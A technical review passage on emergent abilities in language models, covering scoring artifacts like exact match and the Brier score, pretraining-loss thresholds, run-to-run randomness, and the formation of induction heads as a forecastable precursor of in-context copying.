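To test whether learning times were useful, they used a 290-million-parameter model to estimate them for a billion training tokens. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the samples whose tokens had mostly been learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and fewer of those with little to learn in that period. Test loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

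Wang and colleagues trained a model on artificial arithmetic problems, then resumed training from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the run. Each time, they added extra examples of problems that the model had originally learned at about the same time. The extra examples helped most when the model was about to learn those problems anyway, and helped little when it would normally learn them much later. This could be because the later problems depended on the earlier ones, or because they were just slower to learn.

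### Whether the methods create the jumps

Fitting a sigmoid to a token's loss returns a learning time even when the loss has no jump, because every sigmoid has a midpoint. With a small λ, the sigmoid can follow a decline that lasts for most of the run. Showing that tokens are learned abruptly would require comparing how well sigmoids and gradual curves fit each token's loss, and Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. They describe the sigmoid as a simple way to locate the main drop, not as an exact law.

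The close match to the total loss doesn't fill this gap. If each fit is too high at some times and too low at others, the errors can cancel across a million tokens. We could also produce almost any smoothly falling curve by adding up small steps at suitable times.

The loss curves for individual tokens are better evidence. The loss on example tokens dropped at similar times in three runs with different seeds, so random noise is unlikely to explain those drops. But the researchers chose many of the published examples for their clear signal. Fitting one sigmoid per token also allows only one main drop, whereas Michaud and colleagues found that most tokens improved at several model sizes.

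The data-reshaping test shows that learning times carry useful information, but it would probably also have worked if learning were gradual, because extra training on whatever is about to improve should help in both cases. In a second version, Wang and colleagues predicted each sample's progress with a smooth power law instead of a sigmoid, and training was about 1.12 times as fast as normal.

POLCA has a similar problem. Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the moment when a curve's rate of change shifts the most. Every curve has such a moment, so finding it tells us when a breakthrough started only if we already know there was one. For each direction, they also discarded the examples whose loss rose in that direction. This removed about half the examples on average and makes the remaining curves look more like learning.

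In a control experiment with random directions, only 3% of groups had late breakthroughs, compared with 36% with the chosen ones, so grouping curves doesn't automatically produce these late changes. But the best group from random directions was still 90% carries. POLCA seems to detect that carrying differs from other addition, but this result doesn't depend on finding special directions and doesn't show that the model learned to carry suddenly.

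A real jump in one direction is not necessarily a new capability, because movement in other directions may cancel it. I think the evidence that smooth curves can hide abrupt learning is conclusive for artificial tasks. For language models, there is good evidence that different things improve at different times, but weaker evidence that each improves in a jump.

### What the total loss can reveal about precursors

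When the total loss drops visibly, the model has probably learned something it uses widely, and researchers can look for it at that point in training. If the average loss per prediction falls by 0.1 and no prediction's loss falls by more than 5, at least 2% of all predictions must have improved.

We can learn much less from a smooth curve. Suppose a skill matters for one prediction in 100,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those predictions from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by 0.00005, which nobody would notice. A dangerous ability could matter just as rarely in the training text.

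The total loss also doesn't reveal whether skills help one another, compete, or are unrelated, because enough jumps at different times produce a smooth decline in all three cases. If skills are independent, none is a prerequisite for another, but it may still be possible to predict when a skill will appear. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text, since more common skills should come sooner. That requires knowing what the skill is, and the domino effect shows that its timing can also depend on what else the model is learning.

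Measuring the loss separately for each task reveals more, but Minniti and colleagues point out that a jump on one task may reflect a single new skill or several partial ones. In one of their experiments, a task required the network to learn two parities. The loss on that task fell to a plateau when the network learned the first parity, then fell again when it learned the second. In language models, researchers can start to separate such partial skills by comparing the checkpoints at which each one appears.

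## Sudden gains across model sizes: scoring, loss thresholds and chance

Researchers comparing finished models of different sizes usually have only one training run per size and wide gaps between the sizes. A jump in such a comparison can come from the scoring rule, from a threshold in how well the models predict text, or from luck in individual runs. Each explanation fits some cases, but none shows whether the larger model learned something simpler before gaining the new ability.

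### Abilities that appeared with size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They compared models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. One of their examples is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

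The models in this comparison were far apart in size. DeepMind's Gopher family went straight from 7 billion parameters to 280 billion, and its Chinchilla family from 7 billion to 70 billion. These steps multiplied training compute by about 43 and 66, respectively. The scores on either side of such a large step can't show how sharp the rise was, as with widely spaced checkpoints.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on the model. Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks that the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, all from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

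Even when the largest available model fails a task, a larger one may succeed. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. PaLM later beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's training compute and without the major design changes they had suggested.

### How exact match produces a jump

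In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. Exact match gives a point only if all ten are right, which happens with probability p¹⁰. A more forgiving score counts the wrong tokens, which average 10(1 − p).

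| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The first two improvements each remove two errors per answer, but the first barely changes the exact-match score, while the second raises it from 3% to 35%.

A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model that gives a perfect answer once in a thousand attempts will score exactly zero about nine times out of ten, and then look as if it can't do the task at all.

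To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power law, (c/N)^a, where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss), so for an answer of K tokens

exact match = exp(−K · (c/N)^a).

To get the same score on an answer K times as long, a model needs a loss per token K times smaller. If loss falls with model size as a power law with exponent a, the model must be K^(1/a) times larger. For example, if a is 0.5, a ten-token answer needs a model 100 times as large as a one-token answer does. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same factor for answers with several fields that must all be right.

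Under this formula, a longer answer shifts the rise to larger models but doesn't make it narrower on the usual graph, where each step along the axis multiplies model size by ten. Exact match climbs from 10% to 90% as the model grows 22-fold if a is 1, or about 480-fold if a is 0.5. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, so a rise that takes a 22-fold increase could fall between them and look like a single jump. The researchers count such sparse sampling of large models among the causes of apparent emergence, along with the scoring rule and small tests.

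### Scoring the same answers again

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric explains sudden gains on two arithmetic tasks: multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size for answers of four or five digits. Scoring the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct them showed smooth improvement with size. With more test questions, every model beat chance even on exact match. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected when every token must be correct.

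"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also uses published BIG-Bench results to cover models that were not available to query. More than 92% of the emergent abilities hand-labelled by other researchers appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This fits the paper's explanation but is weaker evidence than its arithmetic, because these are also the natural rules for any task with one right answer.

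They also created a jump on purpose. A family of small image networks improved smoothly at recognising handwritten digits. When the researchers gave credit only for classifying a whole group of digits correctly, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as small LaMDA models grew, even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they doubted that exact-match scoring fully explained the jumps, because three tasks that required written answers still showed them under scores that give partial credit.

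Some of those scores are themselves abrupt. BLEU, for example, checks how many single words and runs of two, three and four words an answer shares with a reference, then multiplies the results. An answer that shares no four-word run with the reference scores zero, however many of its words are right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that a small change in the error rate per token can shift the BLEU score sharply.

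They conclude that only some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, which is a narrower claim than the word "mirage" suggests. They say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities.

### Telling right options from wrong ones

Multiple-choice questions raise a different problem, because a larger model can give the right answer a higher probability than a smaller one does and still choose wrongly. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the right option has doubled, but the larger model picks the wrong one.

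In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much the scoring method matters in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute. On a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the listed options, and it fell further when they converted the result to right-or-wrong accuracy.

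Most of the predictability therefore disappears before any threshold is applied, because the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with model size in ways that can't be inferred from the right answer's probability. A smooth score based only on the right answer leaves out what the test is meant to measure.

The Brier score takes the wrong options into account. It adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, the jumps they examined in the LaMDA models disappeared.

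In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object that the Brier score can improve even if a model learns nothing about the questions. For example, if four options are each right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives every option a probability of a quarter has a score of 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks twice as good even though both ignore the question.

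An improvement therefore counts only once the score beats that of a model that always spreads its probability evenly across the answer options. Du and colleagues estimated this baseline for the four LaMDA tasks, assuming that the published scores had been divided by the number of options. On that assumption, only the largest model beat it. The smooth decline among the smaller models would then reflect better-calibrated guessing, without any improvement in answering the questions.

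### A threshold in the pretraining loss

Du and colleagues propose judging how much a model has learned by its pretraining loss, the average loss on the general text used for training, instead of its size. Size alone is a poor guide because a small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large model trained briefly.

They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 sets of questions. They also trained 28 smaller runs from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same text, tokenization and basic architecture.

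Models with the same loss had nearly the same test scores, whatever their size. On eight of the question sets, including reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and a set of school maths problems in both English and Chinese), models of all three sizes stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically assigns a probability of about 11% to the correct next token.

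On the two sets of exam questions, the threshold remained when the scoring changed. The probability the models assigned to the right option also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score began to fall earlier, but it became better than the score for giving every option equal probability only after the loss passed the same threshold. Du and colleagues did not report this check for the maths problems, which they scored by exact match.

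These results show that the choice of metric can't fully explain the pattern on the exam questions. But scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the results show a delayed start more than a sudden rise. Someone who tested only two models, far apart and on opposite sides of the threshold, would see a jump.

The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to this study, because a different mixture of text or a different way of splitting it into tokens would change the loss of an equally capable model. It is unclear why four rather different tests share a threshold. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole reason, because one of the reading tests used a similar format and improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four late tests are harder.

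### Predicting the threshold with fine-tuning

If models below the threshold have already learned part of what a task requires, a little extra training on the task might reveal it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this idea to predict when ordinary prompted models would begin to succeed. After fine-tuning on a task, scores began to rise in weaker models, and more fine-tuning examples moved that point to even weaker ones.

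They describe a model's score with a line that is flat until the pretraining loss L falls to a point E, then slopes upward:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the score at chance and A is the slope. They then let E depend on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

The constants k, α and C come from fine-tuning weak models on different amounts of data, often only a few hundred examples. To predict when a model will succeed without fine-tuning, the researchers extend the curve down to the handful of examples in a prompt.

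They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted point was within 0.1 of the true one in pretraining loss. They then removed the best checkpoints to see how early the method would still work.

| Task | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 3.9 times |
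| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

On the maths problems, one prediction narrowly failed although an earlier one had succeeded, so the limits are not exact. The method also requires the forecaster to choose the task and collect examples of it in advance.

Snell and colleagues also applied their method to a harder set of programming problems called APPS. Without fine-tuning, Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of them, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. The method predicted that models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this prediction because Meta had not trained a larger model on the same data.

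Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can move the threshold, so weak models evidently have something that these examples can build on. But the researchers don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that prompting had failed to reveal or speeds up a change that the model has yet to make. The second possibility would be closer to a stepping stone, but the experiment does not identify the step.

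### Luck in individual runs

All of these comparisons use few training runs at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained up to hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed. On several tasks, the runs at a given size formed two clusters, one that had learned the skill and one that had not.

An invented example shows how this affects a scaling curve. Suppose a successful run scores 100% and a failed one scores 0%, and the chance of success at four model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score over many runs rises steadily through those four values. Someone who trains just one model per size will see a single jump from failure to success about 71% of the time, and it may come at any of the three steps between sizes. In about a quarter of cases, a larger model will do worse than a smaller one.

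To compare real curves, Zhao and colleagues used two measures from BIG-Bench, which Berti and colleagues describe as early indicators of emergence. Both divide the total gain by a typical change from one model size to the next. "Breakthroughness" uses the median change, which one big jump hardly affects, while "linearity" uses the root mean square, which a big jump greatly increases. Both measures equal 4 for scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but for scores of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 90, breakthroughness is 80 and linearity is about 2.

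On a counting task, one seed produced a sharp jump across model sizes and another an almost straight line, with the same data and training settings. The straight line was possible because successful runs also improve gradually with size, and if every run happens to come from the same cluster, the curve follows that gradual improvement. The same seed number gives unrelated starting weights in a larger network, so sharing a seed does not link runs at different sizes.

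| Task | Seeds per setting | What separated the clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of length 40 after training on lengths up to 35 | 200 | Whether the method still worked on longer numbers |
| Counting sequences of length 60 after training on lengths up to 30 | 250 | Whether the method still worked on longer sequences |
| MMLU, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 80 | Whether the model gave valid multiple-choice answers |
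| Turning statements into questions | 80 | Which of two grammatical rules the model applied |

In the addition task, the two clusters appeared abruptly once the network had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. But most runs still failed at those sizes. The most common result jumped only in larger models, while the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually. With only one run per size, researchers could therefore greatly overestimate how large a network must be to learn the task.

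Luck can make larger models look worse. As the counting models became wider, their average accuracy first fell and then rose. Average accuracy among successful runs rose throughout, so the dip came from a lower chance that a run would succeed.

The grammar task shows that a model from a failed training run may have learned something else. To turn "The dog that can't swim will sink" into a question, English moves the main verb's auxiliary, "will", to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "can't", and produces nonsense. The questions in the training data fitted both rules. On sentences where the rules give different results, three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, because they had settled on one rule or the other.

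Zhao and colleagues also used continuous scores, because exact-match scoring could split a smooth spread of abilities into two clusters. For addition, they took the highest loss on any token in each answer, and the runs still formed two clusters. The MMLU losses were also clustered, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). The losses on the general training text had one smooth peak, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the clusters.

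The MMLU experiment is less like normal training than the others. Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers took finished Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained them again on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly all the 0.5-billion-parameter models failed to give valid answers. With 10%, they split into two clusters, and with more than 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. Because most of the knowledge was already in the weights, the experiment shows that relearning a format can depend on luck, but not that a large model gains its knowledge by luck.

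The Pythia models, which were trained from scratch, also acquired skills at different times depending on the seed. Baherwani and colleagues found sharp rises across model sizes even in the probability of the correct token, which is a continuous score. Given these results, a single run per size is weak evidence for either a sharp or a smooth curve.

### Jumps between public releases

Public releases have all of these problems. A new model may solve a test that an earlier one always failed, as happened with AISI's hardest simulated network.

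The score on one test could climb from under 1% to over 70% in a few releases while an index that combines many benchmarks rises steadily.

These two results would be compatible. A score on one test can follow an S-shaped curve, changing little while the test is far too hard and quickly once the model's ability nears the test's difficulty. Suppose the chance of solving a problem is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the model's ability minus the problem's difficulty. As x rises in equal steps from −5 to −3, −1 and 1, the score rises from 0.7% to 5%, 27% and 73%. An index that combines tests of different difficulty smooths out these rises, much as the total loss smooths out the separate jumps in the quantization model.

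But a steady index would not prove that the underlying ability rose evenly. Developers could have found a method that helped especially with the one test, while slower progress on other tests kept the index steady.

Both the test and the index measure only finished models, so they would not show the steps within training. A model that does well on the test could have learned the necessary skills one at a time over months or all together near the end. Finding out would require testing its checkpoints, preferably on simpler tasks than the full benchmark.

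### What partial credit shows

A smoother score can show that a model's answers were getting closer to correct before any of them counted as correct. For example, AISI's count of completed steps in a simulated attack revealed progress that the number of full break-ins did not. Such scores are useful for forecasting, but they do not show that the partial progress helped the model learn the rest.

Some of the improvement in loss may have nothing to do with ability at the task. Suppose a model chooses from 50,000 tokens and the answer to a sum is four digits, each a separate token. If the model spreads its probability evenly over all tokens, its loss on the answer is 4 × ln 50,000, or about 43. If it learns only that the answer consists of digits, the loss falls by almost four fifths, to 4 × ln 10, or about 9, even though the model still can't add. Guessing can also earn credit under stricter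 scores. Snell and colleagues note that always giving the most common answer in the training set gets 2.6% of the maths problems right.

Real progress on parts of a task need not involve stepping stones either. If the earlier quiz on capital cities were marked in groups of ten, with a point only for a perfect group, a model that memorised the capitals one by one would score close to zero for a long time and then improve rapidly. Marking each capital separately would reveal the steady progress, but knowing one capital wouldn't make the next easier to learn.

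A model may be taking intermediate steps toward an ability even while its continuous score stays flat. In the parity experiments, the relevant weights grew while the output stayed at chance, and Parley's transformers learned lower levels of a grammar before they could use the highest one. In Du and colleagues' experiment, models improved at reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning while their exam scores stayed at chance. Those skills are precursors of the exam results, but it is unknown whether they made the exam questions easier to learn, because no run lacked them.

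Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump holds up under different scores, subsets of the test and prompts, then intervening on the model's components to look for a new mechanism. Finding one would not show whether useful steps came before it. In 2022, Wei and colleagues suggested studying that question more directly by building a task out of simpler ones and measuring how each part improves as the ability to do the whole task emerges.

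## Induction heads and other attention circuits: what forms first

Repeating a phrase from earlier in a text is a simple task, and researchers have traced how language models do it down to individual attention heads. Models usually learn it suddenly, so it is a good case for checking whether anything useful forms before performance jumps.

Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", with one token per word. Two attention heads can together predict "Dursley":

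1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token to the position after it. The activations at "Dursley" then also record that "Mrs" came just before.
2. An induction head, in a later layer, operates at the second "Mrs". It attends to the position whose preceding token was also "Mrs", which is "Dursley", and raises the probability of the token there.

A head attends more strongly to an earlier position when the query at the current position matches the key at the earlier one more closely. Both are lists of numbers computed from the activations. In the first layer, the key at "Dursley" carries no information about the token before it, so a query for "Mrs" can't match it. The circuit therefore normally needs two layers. The same two heads work for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred in training.

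Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training to explain in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the total loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

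The models' new mistakes also suggested copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys" when it recurred, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" after "Mrs Dursley" had appeared twice.

To test the link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = s · key at j + (1 − s) · key at j − 1

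Each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. This gives the model previous-token information without a separate head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. Barez and colleagues note that this experiment intervenes on the circuit's formation rather than on a finished model. For large models, however, the evidence was mostly correlational and came from only about 15 checkpoints per run.

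### What determines when the circuit forms

The timing is surprisingly regular. In Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, a formula with two inputs predicts the training step at which induction heads begin to form:

steps ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23%, and doubling the sequence length cuts it by about 35%. The formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size to the formula did not improve the fit.

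Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. They did not form when too few passages contained repeated word pairs. *Patterning* (2026) reports that giving less weight to tokens that follow the induction pattern almost entirely prevented the heads from forming, while giving those tokens more weight made them form faster.

No particular batch of text seems to trigger the jump. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples most influenced the circuit and found them spread evenly across training. The circuit kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window where it normally appears. They conclude that the effect of the data accumulates steadily until the circuit forms abruptly.

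Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, identified some of what comes earlier in a two-layer language model:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one. |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases of three and four tokens and began to use word position. |
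| 6,500–8,500 | The circuit's previous-token heads strengthened. |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved. |

During the second stage, the heads that would later form the circuit began writing to and reading from the same part of the activations, before any sign of the circuit was measurable in their attention patterns or the model's outputs.

### A measurable precursor in public models

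In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether this order could give advance warning. Howe ran five series of Pythia checkpoints, from models with 70 to 410 million parameters, on random sequences that appear twice. The copying score is how much the repetition lowers the model's loss. A reduction of 2 means that the right token typically becomes about seven times as probable. The other two scores measure how much the strongest previous-token head attends to the preceding token, and how much the strongest induction head attends to the token that induction would pick out.

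| Training tokens | Previous-token score | Induction score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| About 2.1 billion (next checkpoint) | – | 0.93 | 9.7 |

At 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was already about ten times its baseline, while the models could barely copy. All five series jumped at the next checkpoint.

The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, which have a different architecture and training data, showed the same order. In the first OLMo generation, the previous-token score was 0.43 after 8 billion tokens, but the copying score was only 0.71. The copying score passed Howe's threshold of 2 by 12 billion tokens. After 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token score of 0.22 and a copying score of −0.14, so repetition gave no advantage yet. It could copy by the next checkpoint tested, at 21 billion tokens.

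Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers to test whether the precursor predicts differences between runs, which public models can't show. The models differed only in their seed and were trained on an artificial language with repeated passages. Each learned to copy somewhere between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token score passed 0.10 a median of 975 steps earlier, and the runs crossed this level in almost exactly the same order as they learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.977).

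A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, and by then the jump was already under way. Small early improvements in copying did not predict the timing of the jump.

Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new runs without changing it. The jump fell within the predicted interval in all ten runs of a wider model trained on text with fewer repetitions, and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the warning and the jump. Across 80 runs, the median warning came 84% of the way to the jump, so a warning at step 5,000 implies copying at about step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. This proportional rule was correct in all five runs at a new learning rate.

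These results make the previous-token score useful for forecasting, but they don't show that the head causes the jump. A seed could slow everything in a run, which would delay both the head's formation and the jump. The training loss gives an equally good ranking, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Runs in which the capability cannot form

A forecast also has to avoid false alarms when the capability isn't coming. Howe trained ten models on the same artificial language without any repeated passages, so induction would not have improved their predictions. Their previous-token scores never rose above 0.061, which was too low to trigger a false alarm. There were also no false alarms for five one-layer models, which can't form the circuit.

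This success depended on the language. Without repetition, the best prediction of the next token required only the current one, so a previous-token head was of no use. Howe then built a "trap" language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one. In ten runs on this language, again without repetition, the previous-token score crossed the threshold every time, between steps 650 and 4,400, so the precursor by itself gave a false alarm in every run.

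Howe solved this by requiring both a high previous-token score and some early improvement in copying at the same evaluation. This rule gave no false alarms in either language. On ten trap-language runs that did learn to copy, it predicted the exact order in which they learned, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. However, the rule relies partly on the first signs of the capability itself, so it might not help with a capability whose outputs stay at chance until the jump.

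### Attention patterns that appear at the jump

Baherwani and colleagues seem to have found a different order. They compared the last Pythia checkpoint that failed a prompt with the first that succeeded. In the counting task, two influential heads attended almost evenly across tokens at the earlier checkpoint and showed clear previous-token and copying patterns at the later one. The model needed both. The companion article, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), reports that giving the earlier checkpoint just these two patterns produced most of the gain.

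Similar changes occurred on other tasks. In one prompt, the model had to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Before the jump, one head attended strongly to "John", and afterwards it attended mostly to "Mary".

Many of the heads with large effects had started to attend to the first token of the text, regardless of the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues excluded these "attention sinks" from these tests because they wanted to find patterns they could interpret. The copying circuit may therefore be only part of what changed.

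Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for real text, so the researchers also built tasks where it is known. In the linear map task, the model receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones, each the parity of three of the originals, so the correct pattern for each new bit attends to exactly those three. A one-layer transformer learned the output bits one at a time. In one case they examined, the loss on a single bit fell abruptly just as two heads began attending to its three inputs. Different seeds learned the bits in different orders, which suggests that no bit was a necessary step towards another.

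When the researchers then added a bonus to every head's attention scores at the correct positions, the model learned the task almost at once. With each output depending on eight bits, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the bonus learned the task in under 1,000.

The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the bits. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits from 16, but only 560 ways to choose three. The companion article compares learning to a search through possible attention patterns, in which more heads give the model more chances to find the right one. This could explain why larger models usually learn these skills earlier. But a longer plateau doesn't prove that the search is random, since the weights of networks learning sparse parity grow steadily before the score changes.

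A second task used rows of cells in which each new cell depends on three neighbours in the row above. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the bonus, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, however long the row was. The model still had to learn the 256 possible rules and work out which one applied, so the plateau came from the difficulty of finding the right attention pattern.

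### How both findings can be right

Howe saw a previous-token head before the jump, while Baherwani and colleagues saw previous-token attention appear during it. The studies measured different things.

| | Howe | Baherwani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Random sequences that appear twice | One prompt, such as counting from 1 to 9 and again to 8 |
| Internal measure | The strongest previous-token head in the early layers | The heads whose new patterns most improve the answer |
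| Key Pythia checkpoints | Steps 512 and 1,000 | Mostly 1,000 steps apart |

Checkpoint spacing could explain some of the difference. Howe's early reading comes from step 512, the last of Pythia's closely spaced checkpoints. If the developers had saved checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, both heads would have been missing at the start and present at step 1,000. Baherwani and colleagues mostly worked with gaps of that size, so they could easily have missed a lead of a few hundred steps.

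Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, shows that the order in which heads seem to form depends on how they are measured. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, previous-token and induction heads seemed to arrive together, but Xu tested no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000. In an OLMo model of the same size, previous-token heads seemed to form much later than induction heads, at 117 billion tokens compared with 23 billion. However, Xu required 30 previous-token heads and only three induction heads to count each type as formed. Howe required just one strong previous-token head, which is enough for a minimal circuit.

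A model's outputs can also lag behind its internal changes. Aoyama and colleagues found that copying accuracy, which counts only the most probable token, rose slightly later than the heads' scores did.

Progress can be hard to see even in a continuous measure such as the probability of the right token. Suppose the odds of the right token start at 1 to 10,000. A hundredfold improvement in the odds raises its probability to only about 1%, and a second raises it to 50%. On a graph of probability, the first improvement is almost invisible. The sharp rises that Baherwani and colleagues report are real changes in what the model would output, but the progress behind them could have been more gradual.

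The two studies probably also captured different events. In one training run, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters learned the counting task only after most of its training. Howe found that Pythia models of that size could already copy random sequences by step 1,000. Unless the counting run was unusual, the model's counting improved sharply long after its first induction circuit had formed.

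In Aoyama and colleagues' study, model size did not affect when induction heads first formed, but larger models learned the counting task earlier on average. A model may therefore have an induction circuit and still need more training before suitable heads handle a particular prompt.

The heads involved can change as well. Xu compared the heads that first passed an induction test with those that passed it at the end of training. Only about a third of these heads were in both groups, because some lost the pattern and others acquired it late. So a model can have a previous-token head early and still develop a new previous-token pattern at a later jump.

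### Is the previous-token head a stepping stone?

A previous-token head is a stepping stone only if it can be learned by itself and makes induction quicker to learn. Whether it meets the first condition depends on the data. In Howe's simple language, it formed only when there were repetitions to copy, so it was probably already part of learning to copy. If so, its growth resembled the hidden growth of the relevant weights in a parity network. In the trap language, however, it formed independently of learning to copy.

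Ordinary text is more like the trap language, because two preceding tokens usually predict the next one better than one does. In the model Hoogland and colleagues studied, some first-layer heads came to attend more to the previous token while the model was learning common phrases, before the induction circuit formed.

The second condition is harder to test. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* divides the circuit into three parts: a first layer that attends to the previous token and copies it forward, a matching step, and a final copying step. The researchers fixed different parts in their correct form from the start and trained the others.

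| Supplied from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A sudden change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention only | A sudden change with a similar shape |
| The whole first layer | A sharper change lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Final copying | A short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and matching | A smooth decline with no plateau |

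Supplying the first layer helped only when it included both the attention pattern and the forward copying. Supplying the final copying step helped at least as much.

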